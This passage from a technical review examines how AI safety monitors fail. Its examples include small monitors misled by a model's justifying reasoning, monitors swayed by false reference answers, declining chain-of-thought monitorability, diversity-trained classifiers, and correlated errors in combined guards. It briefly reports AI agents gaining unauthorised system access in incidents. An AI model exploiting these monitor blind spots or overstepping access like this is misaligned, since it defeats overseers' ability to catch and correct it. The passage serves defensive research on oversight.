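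The monitor was the original Llama 3 8B, which had not gone through this training. It judged each response twice, once from the constitution and the answer alone, and once with the reasoning added. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it flagged from the answer alone but passed after reading the reasoning. This number grew during training on all five tasks, each with about 60 test cases. A larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made the same mistake in 0 to 2 cases out of 60 throughout training.

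The small monitor gave too much weight to the model's reasoning, since the answer was identical both times and only the reasoning was new. It was also too weak, because the larger monitor read the same justifications and was rarely misled. The growth in the count is less informative, because the models committed more violations as training went on, which gave the monitor more chances to reverse a correct verdict. The count also leaves out any violations that the monitor caught only because it could read the reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning did more harm than good.

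Howe and Carroll point out that a cascade like the ones described earlier may not catch these violations, because the justification can lead a small monitor to clear the case instead of passing it on to a larger one.

Motivated reasoning also occurs in far more capable models. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems that contributed, along with failures of operational security. Monitors will have to read reasoning of this kind, though the incidents don't show that the models' justifications would have misled a monitor.

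### Alarms over hints that the model rejected

A monitor that treats any mention of a bad influence as proof will flag models that mention the influence and resist it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, reported a very high rate of such alarms. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, and added misleading hints of eight kinds, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and they scored it with two measures:

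over-sensitivity = (share of responses flagged) × (share of answers the hint left unchanged)

escape rate = (share of responses not flagged) × (share of answers changed to the hinted one)

Averaged over the hints, over-sensitivity ranged from 31% to 59% across the six models, and the escape rate ranged from 1% to 4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the monitor probably reacts to details of the wording, such as a mention of the hint, and overlooks whether the model ultimately resisted the hint.

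Neither measure is an error rate, because multiplying two overall shares doesn't show how often both things happened in the same response. Suppose hints change 30% of answers and a monitor flags exactly those answers. Both measures come to 21% (30% × 70%), although the monitor made no mistakes.

The reported figures are still high enough to reveal a problem. Over-sensitivity for Qwen3-14B was 54.7%. Two shares with that product must add up to at least 148%, so they must overlap in at least 48% of all responses, or slightly fewer allowing for the averaging over hints. In those responses, the monitor raised a false alarm by flagging an unchanged answer.

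The proposed cause is harder to accept. Yang and colleagues also multiplied the share of unchanged answers by the share of responses that mentioned the hint, which gave 7.2% for Qwen3-14B. Dividing this by 54.7% removes the share of unchanged answers from both figures, and shows that Qwen3-14B mentioned the hint only about 13% as often as the monitor flagged it. For the other five models the ratio was between 2% and 10%. Unless the automatic judge missed most mentions of the hint, the great majority of these alarms must have had some other cause. The monitor may have flagged responses too readily, whatever they contained.

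The right-hand columns of the table above give better evidence that a mention by itself sets off alarms. Where behaviour had not changed, the monitor reported an influence in 3% of everyday choices with the implicit detail and 39% with the explicit instruction. In the explicit cases, the model's reasoning often repeated the instruction even though the model didn't follow it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had designed the monitor to count such cases as influence, so its prompt is partly responsible for these alarms. The alarms can cancel the benefit of higher detection. In the rating task, a score that combines detection with correctly passed cases was almost the same for the implicit form (0.49) and the explicit form (0.50).

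It isn't always right to take a rejection at face value, though. The human annotator disagreed with the monitor in 14 of the 120 cases, and in 10 of these the monitor reported an influence and the annotator didn't. In most of the 14, the reasoning discussed the detail and then dismissed it. But the model's behaviour had changed in all 120 cases, so a monitor that reported an influence despite the dismissal was probably closer to the truth than the annotator who accepted it.

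### Judging the argument by its answer

A monitor may also approve faulty reasoning because the conclusion looks right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions, written by three leading models. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. Physicists and language models located the first false step in each faulty solution. The errors are ordinary mistakes, but the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning resemble the work of a model that cheats on a task and still produces an acceptable result.

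Eight monitors checked the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Supplying the answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall (the share of flawed solutions caught) and the share of sound solutions passed, and guessing scores 0.5. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on the solutions with wrong answers, but fell by 8 points on the 24 with right answers and faulty reasoning (95% confidence interval: −20 to +3). The monitors had become better at comparing answers, but there was no sign that they were better at finding errors in an argument. However, the group of 24 is small, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of those solutions.

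In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt presented as correct. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer was right. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had identified the first wrong step in the solution. The monitors passed 55% of these cases when given the false answer, compared with 1% when given the true answer.

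Conversely, when the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct, the share of sound solutions that the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor reported an error in a middle step, where the reference labels listed none.

Nothing else in the prompt changed, so this is direct evidence that monitors give one part of the text too much weight. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that some reliance on a certified answer is reasonable, since a trustworthy answer is evidence about the solution. But the monitors had to find false steps, and the certificate led them to overlook errors they could find without it and to report errors that didn't exist. Monitors in ordinary use seldom have a certified answer, so the result matters most for benchmarks that supply one, and those answers can be wrong. Of 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference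 answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

In the same study, the four weakest monitors did little better than guessing when they weren't given the answer, with balanced accuracies between 0.53 and 0.60. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had a recall of 97% only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.84, but a false certificate still misled these stronger monitors. Compared with having no answer, it cut the share of solutions with wrong answers that Gemini flagged from 84% to 27%, and the share that Fable 5 flagged from 83% to 19%. Using a stronger monitor would therefore not fix these errors, although it did fix the ones that Howe and Carroll found.

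### Does reading the reasoning still help?

A monitor that reads the reasoning generally has much more evidence than one that sees only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A monitor that read only the answers would find such a word in about a third of the cases, while one that also read the reasoning would find one in 88%.

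This probably overstates the benefit. Some of the words, such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", can easily appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, and a model can mention a hint without revealing that it relied on it. The benefit also varies widely by model, as the share of cases with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young's hints, which included a professor's opinion and a leaked answer, were also fairly conspicuous, and this may be why they came up so much more often than the asides in the everyday choices.

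Monitors seem to work better when the reasoning is longer. Yang and colleagues applied eight methods of shortening or extending reasoning to Qwen3-4B. Longer outputs tended to have more mentions of the hint (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer cases the monitor missed. This is weak evidence because it covers one model and eight methods, but it suggests that developers who shorten reasoning to save money may also make it less useful to a monitor.

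Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish comparisons of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but the results aren't comparable across companies because the tasks and measures differ. They also discuss a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, which they consider arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would likely have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time. This is the company's judgement of its own system, not a test result, but it is one of the few statements about a real incident.

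The advantage may be shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. By September, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control than earlier models, could do many more tasks without written reasoning, and was substantially harder to monitor by reading its reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Taylor and colleagues, who test models for the UK government before release, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

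OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that ordinary progress will make models harder to monitor. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture can let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what that reasoning contains. The paper treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. If its prediction is right, more failures will be like those Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured, where the evidence never appears in the chain of thought, so even a stronger monitor can't find it.

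Further training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because training had compressed it or put direct pressure on it to satisfy a monitor. In models without such damage, the method helped both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so the training doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

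## Do diversity penalties make a classifier use more features?

Once a classifier has found one cue that fits its labels, simplicity bias and gradient starvation leave little pressure to learn anything else. Diversity penalties are meant to add that pressure. Researchers usually train several classifiers on the same labelled data and add a term to the loss that grows as the classifiers become more alike. If one relies on harm words, another has to fit the labels in a different way, perhaps by recognising the harm. Almost all the experiments so far have used images.

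### How the methods work

In 2021, Teney and colleagues penalised classifiers for having similar input gradients. An input gradient lists how much a classifier's score would change if each input feature changed slightly, so it shows which features the score depends on. They trained up to 96 small classifiers in parallel, usually on top of a shared network, with the loss

Σᵢ L(gᵢ) + λ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

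where L(gᵢ) is the ordinary classification loss of classifier i, hₖ holds the features of training example k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features and zero when they respond to separate ones. All the classifiers have to be right on the training examples, so they can differ only in how their scores change around those examples. Their predictions then move apart on less familiar inputs.

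Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compared verdicts instead of gradients. Their method, D-BAT, trains one classifier as usual. It then trains another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the original on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. For monitors, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of harm that the original and the new monitor give to an unlabelled input. The penalty for that input is

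A = −log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )

The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the monitors would give opposite verdicts if each drew its verdict at random from its own probabilities. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a related method, DivDis, which aims for independent verdicts rather than opposite ones. It penalises the information that one classifier's verdict gives about another's. Another term keeps the proportions of predicted labels close to those in the training data.

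Projection methods block the directions that an earlier classifier used and then train again. In 2023, Morwani and colleagues took the main directions in the first layer of a trained network, removed them from every input, and trained a new network on what was left. In 2026, Yunis extended the idea to every layer and to many rounds of training. Each round starts from fresh weights. When it ends, the three strongest directions of each weight matrix W join a list V, and in the next round every gradient changes to

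∇W (I − VVᵀ)

which removes any part of the update that lies along a listed direction.

Addepalli and colleagues worked on a single classifier. They had found that a network can represent a useful feature while its output layer mostly ignores it, so their 2022 method makes the output layer retain more of what the network represents. The loss is

L + λ × ‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖

where f(x) holds the features, W is now the output layer's weights, and T is a learned map from the outputs back to the features. Outputs that track only colour can't reveal shape, so they give a poor reconstruction and a high penalty. Addepalli and colleagues first retrain the output layer with the features frozen, then freeze the output layer and refine the features.

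Other penalties act on the neurons within one layer. *WLD-Reg* (Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2023) penalised neurons with similar outputs and cut one network's error on a standard image test by 1.25 to 1.44 percentage points. The test and training images came from the same source, so a network that relied on a shortcut could have made the same gain.

### A worked example

Suppose c is +1 if a request contains the cue and −1 if it doesn't, and h is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it isn't. In the labelled data, c and h are always equal. The original monitor's score is 3c, which gives a harmful training request a 95% probability of harm. A new monitor with the score 3h would fit the labels equally well, and so would an exact copy of the original.

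When a score is a weighted sum, its input gradient is the list of weights. The original monitor's weights on c and h are (3, 0). A copy has the same weights, so its overlap with the original is 9. The monitor that responds to harm has weights (0, 3), so its overlap with the original is 0, and the gradient penalty favours it over the copy.

The disagreement penalty needs unlabelled requests. In this example, half have the cue without the harm, like a question about killing a frozen process, and half have the harm without the cue, like a mildly worded harmful request. A copy of the original monitor agrees with it on every request and has an average penalty of 2.40, while the monitor that responds to harm disagrees on every request and has an average penalty of 0.09. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for colour and shape. If both predict the label perfectly and the original classifier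 uses only colour, then with suitable unlabelled data the classifier that minimises D-BAT's loss uses only shape.

None of these penalties refers to harm, though, so a classifier can also satisfy them by using an irrelevant feature. Let z be +1 for a command and −1 for a question. This difference tends to separate harmful from safe prompts in WildGuard's training data. If it separated them perfectly, a monitor with the score 3z would also fit the labels.

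| Score of the new monitor | Training loss | Gradient overlap | Disagreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3c, a copy of the original | 0.05 | 9 | 2.40 |
| 3h, responds to harm | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3z, form still matches harm in the unlabelled data | 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3z, form unrelated to cue and harm in the unlabelled data | 0.05 | 0 | 1.25 |

The gradient penalty can't tell harm from grammatical form. The disagreement penalty can, but only if the unlabelled data break the link between them.

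The source of the data is an even easier feature for a monitor to use. Suppose the unlabelled requests all come from a different website than the labelled ones and have a recognisable layout. The new monitor could copy the original's verdicts on requests with the labelled layout and reverse them on the rest. It would fit the labels, have a disagreement penalty of 0.09, and still rely on the cue. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when recognising the unlabelled data is easier than learning a different feature.

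Networks also store the same feature many times, so monitors can satisfy methods that compare gradients or remove directions while still relying on the same feature. If activations a and b are both copies of the cue, monitors with the scores 3a and 3b share no activations but always give the same verdict.

### Results with planted and natural shortcuts

In experiments with a planted shortcut, researchers make artificial pictures in which a cue is linked to the label. In natural datasets, any such links come from the photographs themselves. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pictures where the shortcut no longer works or the setting is new.

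| Method | Test pictures | Shortcut | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | Collages of four pictures | Planted | 62.7 | 78.5 |
| Disagreement | Coloured digits | Planted | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Disagreement | Digit joined to clothing | Planted | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Disagreement | Digit joined to vehicle | Planted | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Output reconstruction | Digit joined to photograph, ten classes | Planted | 51.9 | 68.1 |
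| Disagreement | Birds pasted onto backgrounds | Planted in photographs | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Gradient overlap | Activities in new places | Natural | 64.9 | 67.1 |
| Gradient overlap | Objects in a new artistic style | Natural | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| Disagreement | Household objects | Natural | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Disagreement | Tissue scans from a new hospital | Natural | 80.3 | 93.1 |
| Output reconstruction | Average of five collections | Natural | 63.3 | 66.8 |

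On the artificial pictures, the gains ranged from 16 to 78 percentage points. On natural pictures they were mostly between 1 and 4 points, and the gain on household objects was no larger than the variation between runs. The gains on artificial pictures were larger partly because, in most of those tests, ordinary training did little better than chance once the shortcut stopped working, which left much more room for improvement. The training data for text guards lie somewhere between these cases, because harm words predict the label well but imperfectly.

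The tissue scans are the main exception. Hospitals prepare and scan samples differently, and D-BAT had unlabelled scans from the hospital that supplied the test scans. When the unlabelled scans came from another hospital, accuracy was 88.8%, still a large improvement. But on the digits joined to vehicles, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats, instead of vehicles.

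Diversity may not have produced the gains on natural pictures. On the activity photographs, two penalties that apply to each classifier separately did almost as well as the gradient-overlap penalty (67.0% against 67.1%). Those two penalties failed on the collages, where no alternative to the gradient-overlap penalty that Teney and colleagues tried exceeded 65.3%. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, is a simple alternative to output reconstruction. SWAD alone reached 66.9% on the five natural collections, and the two methods together reached 67.9%.

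Projection made networks' mistakes only slightly less alike. Morwani and colleagues measured what fraction of the more accurate network's mistakes a second network also made. On three sets of photographs, this overlap was between 93% and 97% for ordinary pairs and between 79% and 89% after projection. Averaging the two networks' outputs made them more robust to random noise, but they did not test what happens when a cue stops predicting the label.

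Yunis ran that test on the joined digits and vehicles. The first network relied only on the digits, but networks from late rounds had error rates above 70% when each vehicle was swapped for one from the opposite class. In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digits. They relied on the vehicles only after projection had blocked most of what distinguishes one digit from another. A text guard trained this way might learn many synonyms and stylistic habits before it learned anything about harm.

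The method then failed to scale to larger networks. Yunis trained sets of ten on photographs and tested whether their combined features could distinguish new kinds of object. Networks trained with projection reached 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The projected networks were also about as similar to each other as the ordinary ones, by a measure that ignores the order of the neurons. Yunis concludes that the projected networks had probably learned the same features in a different arrangement.

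Penalising that similarity measure directly worked much better on photographs, raising accuracy to 35.7%. It did not help small language models trained to predict the next word, and neither did several penalties and weightings based on the models' outputs. On text from a different source, the ordinary models had an average loss of 7.68 and the alternatives between 7.65 and 7.72, and these differences were mostly within the variation between runs. With the similarity penalty, the language models' internal activations looked different, but the gradients of their prediction loss remained similar. Yunis takes this to mean that the models satisfied the penalty without changing what they predicted.

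### The useful feature has to be available

A penalty on the output layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Addepalli and colleagues measured this limit on images that each join a digit to a photograph. The ordinary network was 51.9% accurate from the photograph alone. When they retrained only its output layer on images whose digits no longer matched the label, it reached 65.1%, so the features contained more information than the output had used. A network trained from the start on such images reached 88.5%, so the ordinary network's features lacked much of the useful information. Their method reached 68.1%, partly because it also refined the features.

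Language models probably represent harm well enough for many monitors. Wang and colleagues found that three models could identify whether a prompt was harmful in cases where probes on their activations failed. But activations also contain much information unrelated to harm. Addepalli and colleagues have not tested output reconstruction when many features are irrelevant. Such features could be a serious problem for a monitor with a single score, because one number can reconstruct only a little of the activations, and that part may be the topic or the writing style. No penalty can help a chain-of-thought monitor when the reasoning omits what influenced the model.

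The starting network matters even when the feature is present. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested D-BAT and DivDis on photographs, using many combinations of architecture and pretraining. Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on a standard image test did not predict which would work.

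Adding more classifiers did not make up for a poor starting network. With D-BAT on the pasted birds, the best classifier's accuracy on the hardest group was 57.1% whether there were two classifiers or five. Larger sets of classifiers did help with the gradient-overlap penalty, so this result may not apply to every method. Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. Suppose a test has two inputs, one harmful and one harmless. One monitor flags both, another flags neither, and a third gets both wrong. No two monitors agree on more than half of the inputs, yet none is right more than half the time. The proof extends this to tests with any number of inputs, using nearly twice as many classifiers as inputs.

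### Unlabelled data have to separate the cue from the harm

Disagreement training works only if the unlabelled data include enough inputs in which the cue does not match the true label. Benoit and colleagues varied how often the two matched in artificial pictures. D-BAT did best when they never matched, and DivDis when they matched half the time. Either method could lose up to 30 points at other match rates, and tuning the strength of the penalty or adding classifiers did not make up the loss.

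In the worked example, if the unlabelled requests contain all four combinations of cue and harm equally often, a monitor that responds to harm agrees with the original on half of them. Its D-BAT penalty is 1.25. A monitor that recognises the unlabelled data and reverses its response to the cue there has a penalty of 0.09, so D-BAT favours the wrong monitor. DivDis would favour the one that responds to harm, because its verdicts on these requests are independent of the original's.

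The best starting network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues used D-BAT to train two kinds of network on the same labelled pictures. With one set of unlabelled pictures, the simpler network reached 89.2% and the more complex one 56.7%. With another unlabelled set, they reached 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively.

Ordinary traffic is a poor source of unlabelled data for a monitor. In the earlier example of a million inputs, 100 are harmful, 30 of those carry the cue, and 1% of the harmless inputs carry it. Classifying by the cue alone is correct on 99% of this traffic because most inputs are harmless and lack the cue. Both methods fall to chance as the cue's accuracy on the unlabelled data approaches 100%. D-BAT would also reward a new monitor for flagging the roughly 990,000 harmless inputs that the original monitor passes.

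An operator could build a better set from harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful requests in mild words, but someone who can collect those already knows the cue and most of the labels, and could train on them directly. The penalties would be most useful when the cue is unknown. Unlabelled data from another hospital helped with the tissue scans even though nobody had selected individual scans to break a known shortcut, which gives some hope for that case. Requests from another platform or language might also help a text guard, provided the monitor didn't just learn to recognise the platform or language.

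### Someone has to choose which classifier to keep

Training for diversity produces several classifiers, and an operator can't use ordinary validation data to choose among them, because the cue still works on that data. In Yunis's experiments, validation error even rose in later rounds as the networks began to use the vehicles, so an operator who kept the most accurate network would discard the ones that had learned this new feature.

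Many of the published results assume that the best classifier in a collection can be identified. Teney and colleagues use the test answers to pick the one they report, and Benoit and colleagues make the same assumption, so these figures show what a perfect choice could achieve. To check that the choice wasn't just luck, Teney and colleagues took the classifier that did best on paintings and tested it on a separate set of photographs. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best classifier from an ordinary collection.

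*Diversify and Disambiguate* first trains classifiers on data in which the cue and the label always coincide, then uses a few extra labelled examples that break the link to choose between them. Its tests cover pictures and text, including MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) had to make a similar choice among deception probes, although it did not train them with a diversity penalty. It selected the probe with the best average performance on 50 labelled responses from each of three datasets, half honest and half deceptive. It also reported an ideal choice, which uses each dataset's own results to pick the best probe for that dataset. Samples of this size can separate a good probe from a very poor one, but not two similar ones, because a recall near 50% on 25 deceptive responses has a standard error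 of 10 percentage points.

Diverse monitors can at least help an operator choose which inputs to label. In the traffic example, suppose one monitor flags the cue and the other flags the harm perfectly. They disagree on only about 1% of inputs, so a random sample of 200 would include about two that help the operator choose between them. The operator could instead label 25 inputs that only the first monitor flags and 25 that only the second flags. In this ideal case, only the second monitor's 25 would be harmful, so the operator would know which monitor to use. Real monitors make other mistakes too, so the result would be less clear.

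### Evidence on safety monitors

We found no direct test of these methods on text guards, chain-of-thought monitors or activation probes, though one may exist. The closest evidence on probes is *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). They trained linear probes to distinguish a model's deceptive arguments from honest ones, then used repeated projection to find further directions that also separated the two. They found 20 such directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

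A developer could therefore train many different probes on the same activations, and they might all respond to the same cue in the text, like the 26 units that tracked colour in the network that Addepalli and colleagues examined. Swapping a suspected cue, as in the tests described earlier, would show whether the probes all depend on it.

The penalties failed in language models, which is weak evidence against applying them to text. Those models had to predict the next word from a large vocabulary, and Yunis thinks this left them little room to represent the text in different ways. A text guard usually chooses between two labels, so it is more like the image classifiers for which the similarity penalty worked. A two-way choice also leaves more room for irrelevant features that fit the labels.

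The image experiments justify trying these methods on monitors, especially probes, which take little compute to train. For two linear probes, the gradient penalty is just the overlap between their weights. But the experiments measured accuracy on pictures, so they can't be used to estimate how much recall a monitor would gain at a fixed false positive rate. A large difference between monitors wouldn't establish a gain either. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Kuncheva and Whitaker which showed that the diversity of a set of classifiers only imperfectly tracks their combined accuracy.

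## Do several monitors together catch what one misses?

An operator can run several monitors on the same input and act if any of them flags it. A harmful input then gets through only if every monitor misses it. How often that happens depends on how often each monitor misses harmful inputs and how often they miss the same ones.

### The joint miss rate

Let M₁ be 1 when one monitor misses a harmful input and 0 when it catches it, and let M₂ do the same for another monitor. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The average of the product M₁M₂ is the joint miss rate J, because the product is 1 only when both monitors miss. The error correlation r is the covariance, J − p₁p₂, divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

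r = (J − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Solving for J gives

J = p₁p₂ + r√( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful inputs, both miss 4% of them when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 12% when r = 0.5. When r = 1, they miss the same 20%, so the second monitor catches nothing new.

A shared cue is enough to make monitors' errors correlate. Suppose half of all harmful requests are blunt and half are mild. Two monitors each miss 2% of the blunt ones and 38% of the mild ones, or 20% overall, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Together they miss 0.04% of the blunt requests and 14.4% of the mild ones. That is 7.2% overall, nearly twice the 4% expected if their errors were fully independent, even though the correlation between their errors is only 0.20.

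Even when two monitors' misses are only moderately correlated, the weaker monitor may catch nothing that the better one misses. If one misses 10% of harmful cases and the other misses 40%, the share missed by both can't exceed 10%, and it reaches that limit at a correlation of r = 0.41.

The formula also shows that improving one monitor's accuracy can help as much as making the monitors more independent. If two monitors each miss 20%, with a correlation of r = 0.5, their joint miss rate is 12%. Halving either one monitor's miss rate or the correlation lowers the joint rate to 8%.

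### A shared budget for false positives

If two monitors each flag 1% of harmless inputs, together they flag up to 2%. Any single monitor would also catch more harm if the operator let it flag 2%, so a fair comparison lets the pair and the single monitor flag the same share of harmless inputs.

In the bell-curve model used earlier for AUROC and recall, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 had a recall of 37% at a false positive rate of 1%. The table compares it with a pair of monitors that each have the same AUROC and whose false alarms never coincide, so each can use half of the total false positive rate.

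| | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 37% | 47% |
| Two monitors, r = 0 | 48% | 60% |
| Two monitors, r = 0.5 | 38% | 48% |

The correlated pair at a 2% false positive rate gains 11 points over the single monitor at 1%, but 10 of those points come from allowing more false positives. If the monitors tend to raise the same false alarms, the pair produces fewer false positives in total, so its thresholds can be lowered without exceeding the limit, which restores some of the advantage.

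### Pairs of guards and probes

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 harmful requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more mildly. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair was WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The pair missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but it flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard alone was allowed to flag 1.8%, it missed 116, so adding WildGuard caught 8 more requests at the same false-positive rate.

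Karne then raised the thresholds until each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. Among pairs that flagged a prompt if either monitor did, none beat the best single monitor. The table shows some of the results as numbers of missed requests, for comparison with 153.

| Pair | Each at its own 1% | Shared 1%, either flags | Shared 1%, if errors were independent | Shared 1%, averaged ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
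| WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 163 | 149 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, attention probe | 116 | 201 | 203 | 192 |
| WildGuard, Qwen3Guard | 166 | 203 | 180 | 181 |
| Linear probe, attention probe | 231 | 276 | 261 | 232 |
| Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard | 240 | 299 | 288 | 302 |

The best pair missed 163 (95% interval 145 to 180), so it was no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone but not clearly worse. All seven monitors together missed 184, because each had only a small fraction of the budget.

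The higher thresholds account for most of the result, which Karne blames on monitors missing the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs had more shared misses than independent errors would predict, but never more than 23 extra. Even with independent errors, only one pair would have beaten 153, and only by 4.

The overlap in the monitors' errors is probably partly hidden because all 344 requests are mildly worded, and mild wording had already lowered every monitor's recall. In the example of blunt and mild requests above, the monitors' errors were correlated over all requests but independent within the mild half, and something similar may have happened here.

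Averaging the monitors' scores can use a shared budget better, because two fairly high scores can together trigger an alarm that neither would trigger alone. Karne ranked each request against the harmless prompts on both monitors and averaged the two ranks. WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard then missed 133 harmful requests, the only pair to miss fewer than 153. This was the best of 21 pairs tested on the same requests, so the gain might shrink on new ones. Averaging also helped the two probes, which together missed 232, compared with 259 for the attention probe alone. It made every pair with Llama Guard 3 worse, because Llama Guard 3's low ranks pulled down the other monitor's high ones.

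### Models from different families

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that different models' mistakes are more alike than people often assume. This weakens the case for combining models from different companies, which is commonly suggested on the theory that different training leads to different mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. The 60% figure doesn't translate directly into a joint miss rate, because two monitors that both pass a harmful input have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The results do suggest that better models have more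 similar misconceptions.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. The task isn't harm detection, but the failure is the same, because neither model flags the error and so nobody checks it.

They mostly used probes on the models' activations. With a probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the joint error rate fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a standard logistic probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and the joint error rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

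The joint-miss formula explains why. For two monitors that each miss 20%, lowering their correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less correlated partner misses 25%, however, the joint rate rises back to 9.5%. Two of the five families in the study had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, mixing families lowered the joint error rate by about one point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

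Accuracy made a larger difference. Using probes instead of the models' own answers, while accepting the same share of claims, lowered the joint error rate from 13.3% to 9.1%. The part due to the individual error rates (p₁p₂) fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the false claims among those that both models had accepted. A detector trained for this on both models' activations had an AUROC of 0.82. One trained on a single model's activations did just as well, and ordinary truth probes reached 0.90. A more accurate monitor therefore worked best for finding shared errors, and adding a second model's activations did not help.

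### Panels of judges

Researchers who use language models as judges often let a panel vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven model families. The main tasks were about inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had 100 human labels.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If k votes each have variance v and an average correlation r̄ with one another, their mean has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r̄)/k. The mean of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

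n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

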